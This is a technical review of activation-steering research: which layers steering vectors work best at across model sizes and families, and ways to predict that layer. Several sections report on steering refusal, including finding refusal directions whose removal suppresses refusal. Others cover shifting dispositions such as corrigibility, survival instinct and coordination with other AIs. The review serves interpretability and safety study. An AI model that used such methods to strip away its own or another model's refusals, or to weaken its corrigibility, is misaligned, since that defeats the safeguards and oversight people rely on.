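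So the best layer for a target depends on the steering strength. Even at a fixed strength, the best layer could differ between inputs. *Where to Steer* (2026) constructs an example with four inputs in which steering works at layer 1 for two inputs and at layer 2 for the other two. Steering at the wrong layer pushes the behaviour in the wrong direction. The example proves that this is possible, but not that it is common in real models.

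### Which depth suits which target

| What the vector has to do | Where it works best (relative depth) | How firm the pattern is |
|---|---|---|
| Set a simple task, such as giving antonyms | 0.05 to 0.25 | Fairly firm: six models and many strengths, but one study |
| Bring up a topic | 0.13 for weddings in GPT-2-XL | Weak: one vector, and the best layer for suppressing a topic moves with strength |
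| Make a model refuse or comply | Mostly 0.25 to 0.5, sometimes later | Weak: results differ between models, measures and kinds of refusal |
| Favour the true answer to a question | 0.3 to 0.45 | Fairly firm: three models with matched strengths |
| Change a disposition such as corrigibility | 0.35 to 0.55 | Fairly firm: sweeps in Llama 2 and Gemma 2 agree |
| Make text more positive | 0.5 or later | Moderate: two studies broadly agree, but both score individual words |
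| Produce one particular answer, such as "Paris" | 0.8 to 0.9 | Moderate: steering peaks late in two models, but at one strength and in one study |

The best-supported difference is between setting a task and producing one answer. The gap spans more than half of the network, which is far too large for noise or a different way of numbering layers to explain. The order of the rows in between is much less certain, because their ranges overlap and the studies used different models, steering strengths and scores.

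## Is the best relative depth the same across model sizes and families?

If steering always worked best at the same relative depth, the best layer in a new model could be found by multiplying its number of layers by that fraction, without testing each one. A fair test has to compare models using the same steering target and method, because the best depth also depends on the target and method.

Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, steered refusal at every layer of three sizes of Llama 2 Chat. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, list the layers they used for personality traits and instructions in models from five families. They took most of these layer choices from other teams' searches.

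### The best layers side by side

The table covers studies that steered at least two models the same way. It leaves out single answers like "Paris" and simple tasks like giving antonyms, which work best near opposite ends of the network.

Relative depth here counts only the layers that have already run. Where a study's numbering is unclear, the table lists its layer numbers as reported, which can be off by one. "Both" means the researchers extracted and injected each vector at the same layer.

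| Study | Target | Models (number of layers) | Best layer | Relative depth | Extraction or injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues | Seven behaviours | Llama 2 Chat 7B (32), 13B (40) | 13; 14 or 15 | 0.41; 0.35 to 0.38 | Both |
| Ali and colleagues | Refusal | Llama 2 Chat 7B (32), 13B (40), 70B (80) | About 13, 16, 32 | About 0.4 | Both |
| Hao and colleagues | Traits such as honesty | Llama 3 8B (32), 70B (80) | 15, 29 | 0.47, 0.36 | Both |
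| Arditi and colleagues | Refusal | Qwen 1.8B (24), 7B (32), 14B (40), 72B (80) | 15, 17, 23, 62 | 0.58, 0.50, 0.55, 0.76 | Extraction |
| Arditi and colleagues | Refusal | Yi 6B (32), 34B (60) | 20, 37 | 0.59, 0.60 | Extraction |
| Xu | Analogies | Gemma 2 2B (26), 9B (42), 27B (46) | 9, 18, 16 | 0.35, 0.43, 0.35 | Both |
| Xu | Analogies | Qwen 2.5 7B (28), 14B (48), 32B (64) | 18, 24, 25 | 0.64, 0.50, 0.39 | Both |
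| Xu | Analogies | Llama 3.1 8B (32) | 11 | 0.34 | Both |
| Sadeghi and Becker | Truthfulness | Llama 3.1 8B (32), Qwen3.5 9B (32), Gemma 3 12B (48) | 10, 14, 21 | 0.31, 0.44, 0.44 | Both |
| Sinii and colleagues | Maths | Llama 3.1 8B (32), Qwen2.5-Math 7B (28) | 9, 16 | 0.31, 0.61 | Injection |
| Heyman and Vandeputte | Evil, sycophancy | Llama 3.1 8B (32), Qwen 2.5 7B (28) | 16, 20 | 0.50, 0.71 | Both |
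| Heyman and Vandeputte | Hallucination | Llama 3.1 8B (32), Qwen 2.5 7B (28) | 16, 16 | 0.50, 0.57 | Both |

Ali and colleagues state their result as a fraction of depth, so their layer numbers here are 0.4 times each model's number of layers. Arditi and colleagues count layers from 1 and read the residual stream at the start of a layer, so the number of layers that have run is one less than the layer number. Sinii and colleagues count from 0 and add the vector after the layer, so the number that have run is one more than the layer number.

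The best relative depth varies less between model sizes within a family than between families. In the six within-family comparisons that give separate layers for each size, the best depths differ by 0.01 to 0.26, with a median of 0.09. Among models of 6 to 12 billion parameters from different families, the gap within each study ranges from 0.07 to 0.30, with a median of 0.17. These medians are based on very few comparisons, and a gap of 0.09 is only about three layers in a 32-layer model, which an ordinary layer sweep can hardly detect.

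### Does the peak move with model size?

In the sweeps by Panickssery and colleagues, the best layer moved from 13 in the 7B model to 14 or 15 in the 13B model, which has eight more layers. It would have moved to layer 16 if the best relative depth were constant, and stayed at 13 if the best layer number were constant. The result is halfway between these predictions, so it doesn't show which rule is right.

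Llama 2 70B is a much better test than the smaller models of whether the best layer has a fixed number or sits at a fixed fraction of the model's depth. Layer 13 is only 0.16 of the way through its 80 layers, while the same fraction as in the 7B model would put the best layer at around 32. Ali and colleagues report a peak about 0.4 of the way through, which rules out a fixed layer number for refusal in Llama 2. They used the same method and the same kind of refusal questions as Panickssery and colleagues, so their results for the two smaller models are closer to a replication than to independent evidence.

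The next table gives the same comparison for other families. Each rule predicts the best layer in a family's largest model from the best layer in its smallest.

| Family and study | Smallest and largest model | Fixed layer number predicts | Fixed fraction predicts | Reported best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, Panickssery and colleagues | 7B, 13B | 13 | 16 | 14 or 15 |
| Llama 3, Hao and colleagues | 8B, 70B | 15 | 38 | 29 |
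| Qwen, Arditi and colleagues | 1.8B, 72B | 15 | 50 | 62 |
| Yi, Arditi and colleagues | 6B, 34B | 20 | 38 | 37 |
| Gemma 2, Xu | 2B, 27B | 9 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen 2.5, Xu | 7B, 32B | 18 | 41 | 25 |

The fixed fraction is closer than a fixed layer number in four of the six rows and almost exact in Yi and Gemma 2. But it is off by 9 layers in Llama 3, 12 in Qwen and 16 in Qwen 2.5. For Qwen 2.5, a fixed layer number is closer.

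The large model's best layer comes earlier than the fraction predicts in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 but later in Qwen, so there is no obvious correction for size that would improve the rule.

Ali and colleagues also found that the best layers for increasing and reducing refusal were two layers apart in the 7B model, one layer apart in the 13B model and the same in the 70B model. They suggest that larger models separate their features more finely. But neighbouring layers usually have similar effects, so a shift of one or two layers could easily be noise.

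### Are larger models harder to steer?

Ali and colleagues found that the peak effect shrinks with model size. They fitted this curve, where x is the number of parameters in billions and y is the peak effect:

y = 0.081 + 2.4·e^(−0.42x)

The curve gives a peak effect of 0.21 for the 7B model, 0.09 for the 13B model and 0.08 for the 70B model. Nearly all of the decline is between the 7B and 13B models.

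A curve with three adjustable constants can pass exactly through three points, so a good fit to three models is no evidence that the relationship is exponential. The curve also can't be right for models below about 2.3 billion parameters if y measures a change in probability, because it gives values of y greater than 1. It levels off at 0.081 only because the largest model in the data had an effect of about that size.

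The drop between 7B and 13B does have other support. Panickssery and colleagues steered both models at layer 13, and these are the gaps in probability between adding and subtracting each vector:

| Behaviour | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.60 | 0.19 |
| Corrigibility | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| Hallucination | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| Myopic reward | 0.33 | 0.22 |
| Survival instinct | 0.35 | 0.35 |
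| Sycophancy | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Refusal | 0.47 | 0.30 |

The gap is smaller in the 13B model for six behaviours and the same for survival instinct. The average gap falls from 0.44 to 0.26. Layer 13 is slightly before the 13B model's usual best layer, which may partly explain the drop.

Ali and colleagues suspect that the vector has less effect in larger models because more computation follows it. Their curve doesn't fit this explanation well. At a relative depth of 0.4, about 19 layers remain in the 7B model, 24 in the 13B model and 48 in the 70B model. The curve falls by 0.12 from the 7B model to the 13B model, which has five more layers remaining, but by only 0.01 from the 13B model to the 70B model, which has another 24.

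Steering strength is another possible cause. Hao and colleagues' results for Llama 3 suggest that a coefficient suited to a small model can be too low for a large one. Researchers would need to tune the strength separately for each size to find out whether large models resist steering.

Ali and colleagues also found that, in all three models, subtracting the refusal vector had a larger effect than adding it. They think safety training has already pushed refusal close to its maximum, leaving more room to reduce it. The size of the effect would then depend on how often each model refuses without steering, which is another reason not to treat the curve as a general law of steering.

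### Refusal directions in Qwen and Yi

Arditi and colleagues selected refusal directions for Qwen and Yi from relative depths of 0.50 to 0.76, all later than the peak of about 0.4 in Llama 2. Qwen and Yi aren't necessarily best steered later, because their search ranks directions by how much removing them from every layer reduces refusal.

The search also excludes the last fifth of the network. In Qwen 72B, which has 80 layers, the latest layer allowed is 63, and the search picked layer 62. A later layer might have scored better if it had been eligible. Arditi and colleagues excluded the final layers because directions there may be close to those for individual tokens. Removing such a direction could stop the model from writing "I" or "As", the usual first words of a refusal, without affecting a more general feature.

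Qwen 72B also shows that a late injection can work. Its vector was selected at layer 62, a relative depth of 0.76, which is well outside the middle. To be selected, the vector had to raise the average log-odds of a refusal above zero on harmless requests when added at that layer. But that score covers only the first token of the response, such as the "I" of "I'm sorry", so a late vector could pass by directly making those tokens more likely.

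The choice of layer is also uncertain because the search used only 32 harmful and 32 harmless instructions for validation, and layers far apart in the model could have almost equal scores. The difference between a relative depth of 0.50 in Qwen 7B and 0.58 in Qwen 1.8B may therefore mean little, though the gap between 0.50 and 0.76 is harder to dismiss.

### Qwen peaks later than Llama

The clearest family difference is between Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen models of similar size. Four sources in the first table have results for both, and in all four, Qwen's best layer has a greater relative depth. The gap is 0.30 for analogies, 0.29 for maths, 0.13 for truthfulness, 0.21 for evil and sycophancy, and 0.07 for hallucination.

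The difference in layer count doesn't explain this. Qwen 2.5 7B has four fewer layers than Llama 3.1 8B, yet its best layer usually has a higher number as well as a greater relative depth. The way steering vectors are extracted doesn't fully explain it either, because Sinii and colleagues trained a separate vector for each layer and still found a large gap.

In at least one exception, Azizi and colleagues found that the best layer for steering away from toxicity was at a relative depth of 0.36 in Qwen 2.5 7B and 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B, though they tried only three layers in each. The evidence also comes from very few models, since every comparison uses the same Llama model and all but the truthfulness comparison use Qwen 2.5 7B or its maths version. The larger Qwen 2.5 models in Xu's study peak earlier, so the pattern may be specific to one model rather than shared by the whole family.

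Heyman and Vandeputte's results suggest what determines the best depth in each model. They compared a model's activations with and without a prompt to express a trait, and measured how much each layer contributed to the difference. Several layers contributed a lot, some contributed almost nothing, and the total contribution started to level off after a certain depth. In eight of nine combinations of model and trait, the layer used for steering was the last one with a large contribution or the layer right after it.

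On this account, steering works best just after the model has turned a written instruction into an internal state. If Qwen 2.5 7B finishes this step later than Llama 3.1 8B, its best steering layer should also come later.

The eight-out-of-nine result is weaker evidence than it appears. The layers for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B come from an earlier study of persona vectors by Chen and colleagues. That study did not include the third model, Llama 3.2 3B, and Heyman and Vandeputte set its layer to 16 of 28 themselves. The three traits also behave almost identically within each model, so the nine combinations amount to little more than three separate cases.

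### Different instructions, different layers

For instructions such as "answer in lowercase", Heyman and Vandeputte used the layers that had worked best for Stolfo and colleagues, who steered four models. Layers are counted from 1, and relative depths are in brackets:

| Instruction | Phi-3-mini (32 layers) | Mistral 7B (32) | Gemma 2 2B (26) | Gemma 2 9B (42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer in capitals | 27 (0.84) | 29 (0.91) | 12 (0.46) | 27 (0.64) |
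| Answer in lowercase | 19 (0.59) | 19 (0.59) | 18 (0.69) | 24 (0.57) |
| Use a set number of bullet points | 16 (0.50) | 16 (0.50) | 16 (0.62) | 9 (0.21) |
| Highlight a set number of sections | 21 (0.66) | 25 (0.78) | 13 (0.50) | 39 (0.93) |
| Avoid commas | 21 (0.66) | 15 (0.47) | 12 (0.46) | 24 (0.57) |

The layers for lowercase are similar in all four models, but those for the other instructions are not. Even within the Gemma family, the layer for bullet points is at a relative depth of 0.62 in one model and 0.21 in the other. The model with the deeper layer for bullet points has the shallower layer for highlighted sections.

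These five rows show more variety than the full list of 26 instructions. In 68 of the 104 combinations of model and instruction, the layer is exactly halfway through the network (13 of 26, 16 of 32 or 21 of 42). Separate searches with ordinary sampling error would be unlikely to agree so precisely. The halfway layer may have been a default for instructions where no layer stood out, in which case those 68 entries are weak evidence of where steering works best.

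Steering was also not very successful on these instructions. When Heyman and Vandeputte repeated the method of Stolfo and colleagues on the formatting instructions, the models followed them 20% to 39% of the time, compared with 7% to 12% with neither steering nor a written instruction. So few successes make the choice of layer less reliable.

### Function vectors in 36 models

The broadest comparison of models is *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025), which covers up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It tests whether a vector can replace worked examples in a prompt for tasks such as antonyms, past tenses, capitals and translation.

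The researchers used two kinds of vector. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads, which can be in many layers, so it has an injection layer but no single extraction layer. A task vector is the model's internal state after it has read worked examples, and it replaces the state at one layer instead of being added to it. They tried every layer for both kinds, and for function vectors they also tried eight values each for the strength and the number of heads.

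They report that the best layer varies widely between models and tasks, and that some models respond at no layer. These are the shares of model-task combinations in which the vector recovered at least a given part of the accuracy the model reaches with five worked examples:

| Vector | At least 50% recovered | At least 90% recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Function vector, default settings | 47% | 20% |
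| Function vector, full search | 76% | 52% |
| Task vector, best layer | 69% | 35% |

Many combinations fail even at their best layer, so no rule about relative depth can help with them. Task vectors often work well at their best layer but badly on average across layers, so guessing the wrong layer can greatly reduce performance. However, task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven models with at least 13 billion parameters.

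Nadaf found that steering towards simple tasks works best in the first quarter of the network, but Da Silva and colleagues' results weaken the case for generalising from this. The disagreement may be partly because Nadaf constructed the vectors differently, but Da Silva and colleagues' wider range of models may matter too.

The researchers also compared the models' number of layers and attention heads, vocabulary size and several other architectural features, but found no clear pattern that could explain why some models respond so badly. The models do differ in how their predictions develop. In most, the logit lens gives possible answers almost no probability until a certain layer, which varies between models, where the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers rise together.

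To measure when a model stops changing its residual stream, Da Silva and colleagues define a quantity they call apathy:

A(r, h) = (1 + cos(r, h)) · (‖r‖ − ‖h‖)

Here r is the residual stream, h is the output that an attention or feed-forward sublayer adds to it, and cos is their cosine similarity. Apathy is high when r is much longer than h and the two point in similar directions. Apathy seems to start rising at about the same layer as the top token's probability.

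If steering has to come before the model starts to favour particular tokens, differences in this layer's position could explain why the best relative depth differs between models. Da Silva and colleagues did not compare apathy with the best steering layers, so this remains a guess. Apathy is also a flawed measure because it doubles when the stream and the addition both double in length, even though the addition matters as much as before. Because streams tend to grow with depth, apathy would rise in later layers even if the model kept changing the stream at the same relative rate.

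### How far can the fraction be trusted?

The first table lists 23 best layers for steering, not counting the extraction layers for Qwen and Yi. Of these, 19 are at relative depths between 0.3 and 0.5. The other four all come from Qwen 2.5 7B or its maths version, with values from 0.57 to 0.71.

For behaviours like these, a relative depth of 0.3 to 0.5 is a sensible range to search first. It covers about seven layers in a 32-layer model and 17 in an 80-layer one. If the last layer in the range works best, the search should continue to at least 0.75, which would have found the best layer in all four exceptions. The largest models in the table have 70 to 72 billion parameters and 80 layers, so the range is less certain for deeper models.

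A single fraction is a much worse guide, because the best depth in one model can work poorly in another. In Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness results, steering works best in Llama at a relative depth of 0.31, but that depth gives only 45% of the best effect in both Qwen and Gemma. Steering works best in those two models at 0.44, where Llama keeps 72% of its best effect. A compromise of 0.38 gives 93% in Llama, 66% in Gemma and 52% in Qwen.

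Anyone willing to train the vectors may be able to avoid choosing a layer. Heyman and Vandeputte trained constant vectors to reproduce the changes in activations that a prompt causes, either at one layer or at all of them. They then compared how strongly the answers showed the trait, on a scale from 0 to 100, at a strength where the answers were as coherent as prompted ones:

| Model | One layer | All layers | Prompt |
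|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 57.4 | 95.8 | 91.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.1 | 91.3 | 95.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 48.8 | 83.6 | 71.6 |

Steering at all layers is far more effective than steering at one in all three models, and it beats the prompt in two. It also involves training about 30 vectors instead of one. The single-layer scores might improve with a better choice of layer, because Chen and colleagues chose the layers for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B using difference-in-means vectors rather than trained ones.

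## Can the best layer be predicted without trying them all?

No single relative depth works in every model, so researchers usually repeat the layer sweep for each new model and behaviour. Hundia and colleagues needed 110 steered runs per behaviour, and for open-ended answers another language model had to grade the output of each run. Several methods try to avoid these runs by ranking layers from activations recorded without steering, which researchers already need to compute a difference in means.

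These methods also test explanations for the middle-layer peak. Unsteered activations can show how clearly a layer represents a behaviour, but not how an added vector will affect later layers. If ranking layers by their unsteered activations identifies the best ones, differences in vector quality probably explain much of the peak. If the ranking favours layers that steer badly, something else must matter too, such as how many layers remain after the vector is added.

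### Measuring the gap between two groups

Hundia and colleagues rank layers by the discriminability index, d'. They took it from earlier work by Braun, who had used it to predict how well a behaviour can be steered at one fixed layer. To compute it, they place every training activation a on the line that runs through the averages of the two groups:

κ(a) = 2 (a − μ) · v / ‖v‖²

Here v is the difference in means and μ is the point halfway between the two averages. On this scale, the examples that show the behaviour average +1 and the others average −1. The index is the gap between the groups divided by their typical spread:

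d' = |mean κ⁺ − mean κ⁻| / √(½ (var κ⁺ + var κ⁻))

In an invented example, each group has three examples, and we measure their positions along v at two layers:

| | Layer 10 | Layer 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Examples that show the behaviour | 6, 8, 10 | 7.5, 8, 8.5 |
| Examples that don't | 0, 2, 4 | 1.5, 2, 2.5 |
| Gap between the averages | 6 | 6 |
| Standard deviation within each group | 1.63 | 0.41 |
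| d' | 3.7 | 14.7 |

The gap is the same at both layers, but d' is four times as large at layer 14 because the examples in each group lie closer together. If every activation at a layer doubled in length, the gap and the spread would both double and d' would stay the same. The growth of the residual stream with depth therefore doesn't bias the ranking.

There is a plausible reason for d' to predict steering. Adding v with a coefficient of 1 raises κ by exactly 2, which moves the average example without the behaviour to the average position of those with it. This shift takes nearly every example past the midpoint between the two averages if the κ values within each group are close together, but if they are widely spread, some examples start too far back to reach it.

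### Three layers instead of 22

Hundia and colleagues tested the ranking on five behaviours in three models, with layers 10 to 31 as candidates. They tried five steering strengths at either the layer with the highest d', which takes 5 steered runs, or the three layers with the highest d', which takes 15. They calculated how much of the best layer's improvement these layers achieved.

In multiple choice, the top-ranked layer recovered a median of 83% of the best improvement, and the best of the top three recovered 97%. The table gives both figures for each case, calculated from the reported accuracies, with the top-ranked layer first and the best of the top three second.

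| Behaviour | Gemma-2-9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | 100%, 100% | 56%, 75% | 97%, 97% |
| Corrigibility | 83%, 83% | 100%, 100% | 79%, 90% |
| Hallucination | 63%, 69% | 27%, 68% | 53%, 100% |
| Survival instinct | 75%, 75% | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Sycophancy | 92%, 100% | Worse than no steering | 100%, 100% |

Some of the layer choices were poor, which the medians don't show. For hallucination in Llama, the top layer raised accuracy from 0.36 to 0.48, while the best layer reached 0.80. For sycophancy in Llama, where even the best layer barely helped, the chosen layers lowered accuracy from 0.86 to 0.82.

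It's also unclear how much d' adds to the rule of thumb, because Hundia and colleagues compared it with the full sweep but not with a fixed middle layer. In Llama and Qwen, the best layers for multiple choice were all between 11 and 18, except for layer 20 for sycophancy in Llama. Always steering at layer 14 might have worked nearly as well.

### Free text, and a preference for late layers

For open-ended answers, Hundia and colleagues told each model in a system prompt either to show a behaviour or to show its opposite, and used the two responses as a pair. They computed vectors from activations at three different places in the text:

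| Source of the activations | Median recovered, top layer | Median recovered, top three |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens of the response | 89% | 100% |
| Last token before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

Averaging over the response gives the most reliable layer ranking, but it still fails in some cases. For survival instinct in Llama, the score rose from 0.23 to 0.50 with the top three layers and to 0.76 with the best layer. With vectors from the last token before the response, Llama's hallucination score reached 0.60 with the top three layers and 0.97 with the best layer.

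The index d' is useful for comparing layers with the same kind of vector, but not for comparing kinds of vector. Vectors from the last token before the response reached maximum d' values of 15.6 to 29.3 across the three models, while vectors averaged over the response never exceeded 6.9. Yet ranking layers by d' identified good layers more reliably with the averaged vectors.

Qwen's failures with vectors from the last response token are the most informative. For corrigibility, hallucination and sycophancy, the layers with the highest d' were between 24 and 30, but steering worked best between layers 14 and 18. These are the scores:

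| Behaviour in Qwen | No steering | Top three layers by d' | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| Sycophancy | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

In the late layers, the two groups were further apart relative to their spread, but adding the vector had much less effect. This agrees with the earlier evidence that a behaviour can remain readable in layers where steering is weaker. The success of d' elsewhere suggests that clear separation often goes with good steering, but these cases show that separation alone doesn't guarantee it.

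Hundia and colleagues also tried to use κ to tell whether steering had worked on a particular answer. In multiple choice, κ did this almost perfectly for the three behaviours with a maximum d' of 5 or more, but was near chance for survival instinct and sycophancy, which had a maximum d' of 2.5 or less. Results for open-ended answers were inconsistent. The activations can narrow down the choice of layer, but someone still has to check the steered text.

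### When every probe is nearly perfect

Probe accuracy is a more familiar measure of how readable a behaviour is at each layer. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) used it in *The Anatomy of Alignment* to check a choice of layer in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They trained an adapter that reads the residual stream at one layer and adjusts sparse-autoencoder features there to bring the model's answers closer to those people prefer.

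They chose the layer by sweeping over layers and sparsity settings to find an adapter that adjusted few features and still had a low loss on the preference data. A method based on linear probes, which needs less compute, then supported their choice. Such a shortcut saves more compute here than in ordinary steering, because every extra layer in the sweep needs its own training run.

This is encouraging but limited evidence for choosing layers with probes. Both models belong to the same family, and Ferrao and colleagues used the probes to confirm a choice they had already made. Their adapter also computes a new adjustment for each activation, so its best layer might not suit a fixed steering vector.

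Probe accuracy has a mathematical limitation as well. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a classifier that splits them at the halfway point has an accuracy of Φ(d'/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution:

| d' | Accuracy | Expected errors in 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.1% | 159 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 23 |
| 6 | 99.87% | 1.3 |
| 8 | 99.997% | 0.03 |

Layers with a d' of 6 and 8 would probably both score 100% on a test of 50 examples, so accuracy couldn't rank them. The index still could, because it also measures how far the examples are from the boundary. In the invented example above, the halfway point separates the groups perfectly at both layers, but d' is 3.7 at one and 14.7 at the other.

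Sadeghi and Becker's probes and Billa's classifiers stayed accurate at layers where steering did little or nothing. A graded measure can rank these layers, but the results for Qwen show that the ranking may still be wrong.

Billa's own predictor avoids this problem by using the logit lens to measure whether a layer favours the right token, but it works only for targets with one known answer.

### Choosing the layer where examples differ most

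Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026), in *TOPOSTEER*, propose a score that can rank layers in the opposite order to d'. It measures how much the individual differences between paired examples vary. The calculation for one layer has four steps:

1. Record the activations for both members of each pair, then rescale each coordinate to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across all the activations.
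2. Subtract the activation of one member from that of the other, which gives one difference vector per pair.
3. Treat each difference vector as a point and join all the points with straight links, using the least total length. This network is called a minimum spanning tree.
4. Add up the lengths of the links. The layer with the largest total is the one to steer.

Suppose there are three difference vectors, at (1, 0), (2, 0) and (2, 2). The shortest tree has links of length 1 and 2, so the score is 3. Moving all three points by (5, 5) would leave the score at 3, while doubling every distance between them would raise it to 6. The score therefore does not depend on the average difference, which is the steering direction, except indirectly, through the rescaling in the first step.

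If the examples at a layer spread twice as far around the same averages, d' halves but the tree doubles in length, provided the rescaling stays fixed. Nguyen and colleagues prove this reversal for D, the share of the variance along the steering direction that comes from the gap between the groups. With groups of equal size, D and d' are related like this:

D = d'² / (d'² + 4)

D rises whenever d' rises, so the two rank layers identically when researchers compute them from the same activations along the same direction.

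Nguyen and colleagues tested six behaviours, such as conscientiousness and forming alliances, using about 700 pairs to compute the vectors and 100 held-out examples for each. The table gives the average probability of the target answer, in per cent, when they steered one layer with a coefficient of 1. For the last column, they scaled every difference vector to the same length before building the tree.

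| Model | No steering | Layer with highest D | Random layer from the middle third | TopoSteer | TopoSteer, equal lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B | 66.7 | 72.8 | 70.5 | 72.8 | 72.8 |
| Llama 8B | 77.6 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 83.4 | 82.7 |
| Qwen 3B | 64.3 | 61.1 | 63.9 | 64.9 | 71.8 |
| Qwen 7B | 85.2 | 85.9 | 85.6 | 85.8 | 85.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 82.7 | 82.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 83.2 |

TopoSteer beats a random middle layer in all five models, but by an average of only 1.4 points, and most of that gain comes from the two Llama models. In the two larger Qwen models, all the methods are within 0.6 points of one another. A random middle layer is also a weaker baseline than a carefully chosen fixed layer.

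Nguyen and colleagues also compared TopoSteer with LayerNavigator, an earlier method that adds to D a measure of how consistently the difference vectors point the same way. They report that TopoSteer did better in 10 of 15 combinations of model and number of steered layers. That count matches the version with equal lengths, but in their results table the original score did better in seven combinations, worse in seven and the same in one.

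The closest comparison with trying every layer uses the method from *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models*, which steers each layer in turn on 200 validation prompts. Averaged over one, two and three steered layers, it reached 81.3%, compared with TopoSteer's 78.9%, but took 16 minutes to TopoSteer's 8. Part of its higher score may come from choosing layers separately for each prompt.

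The largest gain in the table was in Qwen 3B, where the version with equal lengths unexpectedly selected the last of the model's 36 layers for all six behaviours. The effect of a vector added that late can't depend on the question, but it could still raise the average by making one answer more likely throughout, if the unsteered model gives the other too often. Reporting results separately for questions whose target answer is "Yes" and those whose target is "No" would show whether steering had only corrected that bias.

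TopoSteer also doesn't clearly explain why some layers are good for steering. If a layer's difference vectors vary widely, their average should represent each of them less well, which seems like a reason to avoid that layer. The proofs show how the score differs from separability, but not why more variation should help. Nguyen and colleagues also tried many related scores, and none was best for every model and behaviour.

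Separability also looks less reliable in these results than in the multiple-choice results for d'. In Qwen 3B, D was highest at layers 20 to 23, just past the middle, and steering there was worse on average than not steering. But Hundia and colleagues tuned the steering strength at each layer, while Nguyen and colleagues kept it at 1, so some of these layers may have received the wrong strength.

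### A different layer for each prompt

The predictors so far choose one layer for a whole behaviour. *Where to Steer* predicts a layer for each prompt, and tests this on 13 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. The researchers steered the model on each prompt with seven coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to the log-odds of the target answer over the alternative. They measured steerability as the slope of that line.

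The best layer for each prompt, identified in hindsight, was on average 3.8 layers away from the best fixed layer in Llama and 6.5 layers away in Qwen, or 12% and 16% of the network. Using each prompt's best layer would have raised steerability by 55% in Llama and 86% in Qwen.

These gains are an upper limit rather than a realistic target. The best of 32 or 40 layers for a prompt can never do worse than the fixed layer, so even small, unpredictable differences between prompts produce a gain. The practical benefit depends on whether the best layer can be predicted for new prompts.

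To predict it, the researchers turn a prompt into a vector with a separate text-embedding model, and a small neural network maps that vector to a layer. They tested this both with one difference-in-means vector for all prompts and with a method that also computes a new steering vector for each prompt:

| Steering vector | Model | Steerability, best fixed layer | Steerability, predicted layer | Gain |
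|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same for every prompt | Llama | 1.26 | 1.50 | 19% |
| Same for every prompt | Qwen | 1.49 | 1.68 | 12% |
| Adapted to the prompt | Llama | 2.10 | 2.36 | 13% |
| Adapted to the prompt | Qwen | 1.89 | 2.07 | 10% |

With the same vector for every prompt, raising the coefficient by 1 multiplies the odds of Llama's target answer by about 3.5 at the fixed layer and 4.5 at the predicted layer. Steering pushes 75% of prompts in the right direction at the fixed layer and 85% at the predicted layer. Predicting the layer still worked better on average when the researchers changed the system or user prompt, and the method also worked in Qwen3-32B.

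The gains show that some of the variation between prompts is predictable, but predicting the layer achieves only a small part of the gain from choosing it in hindsight. Adapting the vector to the prompt helps more than adapting the layer. With the layer fixed, adapting the vector raises steerability by 67% in Llama and 26% in Qwen.

Predicted layers also mostly beat the fixed layer for open-ended answers. When the researchers steered Llama towards safer answers, the fixed layer had almost no effect on average (a steerability of −0.05), while predicted layers reached 0.86. Predicted layers did slightly worse than the fixed layer in one case, when the researchers steered Qwen towards truthful answers with adapted vectors.

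The network predicted the best layer for only about 40% to 45% of prompts on the open-ended tasks. The researchers point out that the second- or third-best layer for a prompt can still work better than the fixed layer.

This approach still requires a layer sweep. To train the network, the researchers had to find the best layer for each of about 400 prompts per multiple-choice behaviour, which meant trying 32 layers per prompt in Llama. The approach makes sense for someone who would run a full sweep anyway and then steer many similar prompts.

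If the best layer varies this much between prompts, the peak of an ordinary sweep, which averages over prompts, may be the best layer for few of them. Suppose half of the prompts respond best at layer 9 and half at layer 17, and each prompt's response follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of five layers. The averaged curve has a single peak at layer 13, which isn't the best layer for any prompt. Steering there gives each prompt 73% of the effect it would show at its best layer. Real prompts won't fall into two such neat groups, but prompts that respond best at other layers can still produce a smooth peak in the middle.

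### A procedure for choosing a layer

For a disposition such as corrigibility, these results support a short search in place of a full sweep:

1. Compute a difference-in-means vector and its d' at every layer. For free text, average the activations over the whole response.
2. Take the three layers with the highest d' at relative depths between 0.3 and 0.75, and add the layers nearest 0.4 and 0.5. The upper limit excludes most of the late layers that misled d' in Qwen, and the two extra layers provide a check on the ranking.
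3. Steer at each of these layers with about five strengths, scaled to the length of the residual stream. In a 32-layer model, this takes 25 steered runs instead of 160.
4. Score the kind of output the model will actually produce, and reject settings that damage fluency. Test an unrelated skill too. The adapter that Ferrao and colleagues trained for Gemma 2 9B improved its preference score but cut its accuracy on maths problems from 76% to zero.
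5. If no layer clearly beats the unsteered model, or the best one is at the edge of the range, run the full sweep. Do the same if the results differ widely between the five layers, because a better one may lie between them.
6. Measure the final effect on new questions, and look at individual prompts as well as the average. If many of them move the wrong way, try adapting the vector or the layer to the prompt.

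The search should start near the end of the network instead if the target is a particular word, and near the beginning if it is a simple task such as giving antonyms.
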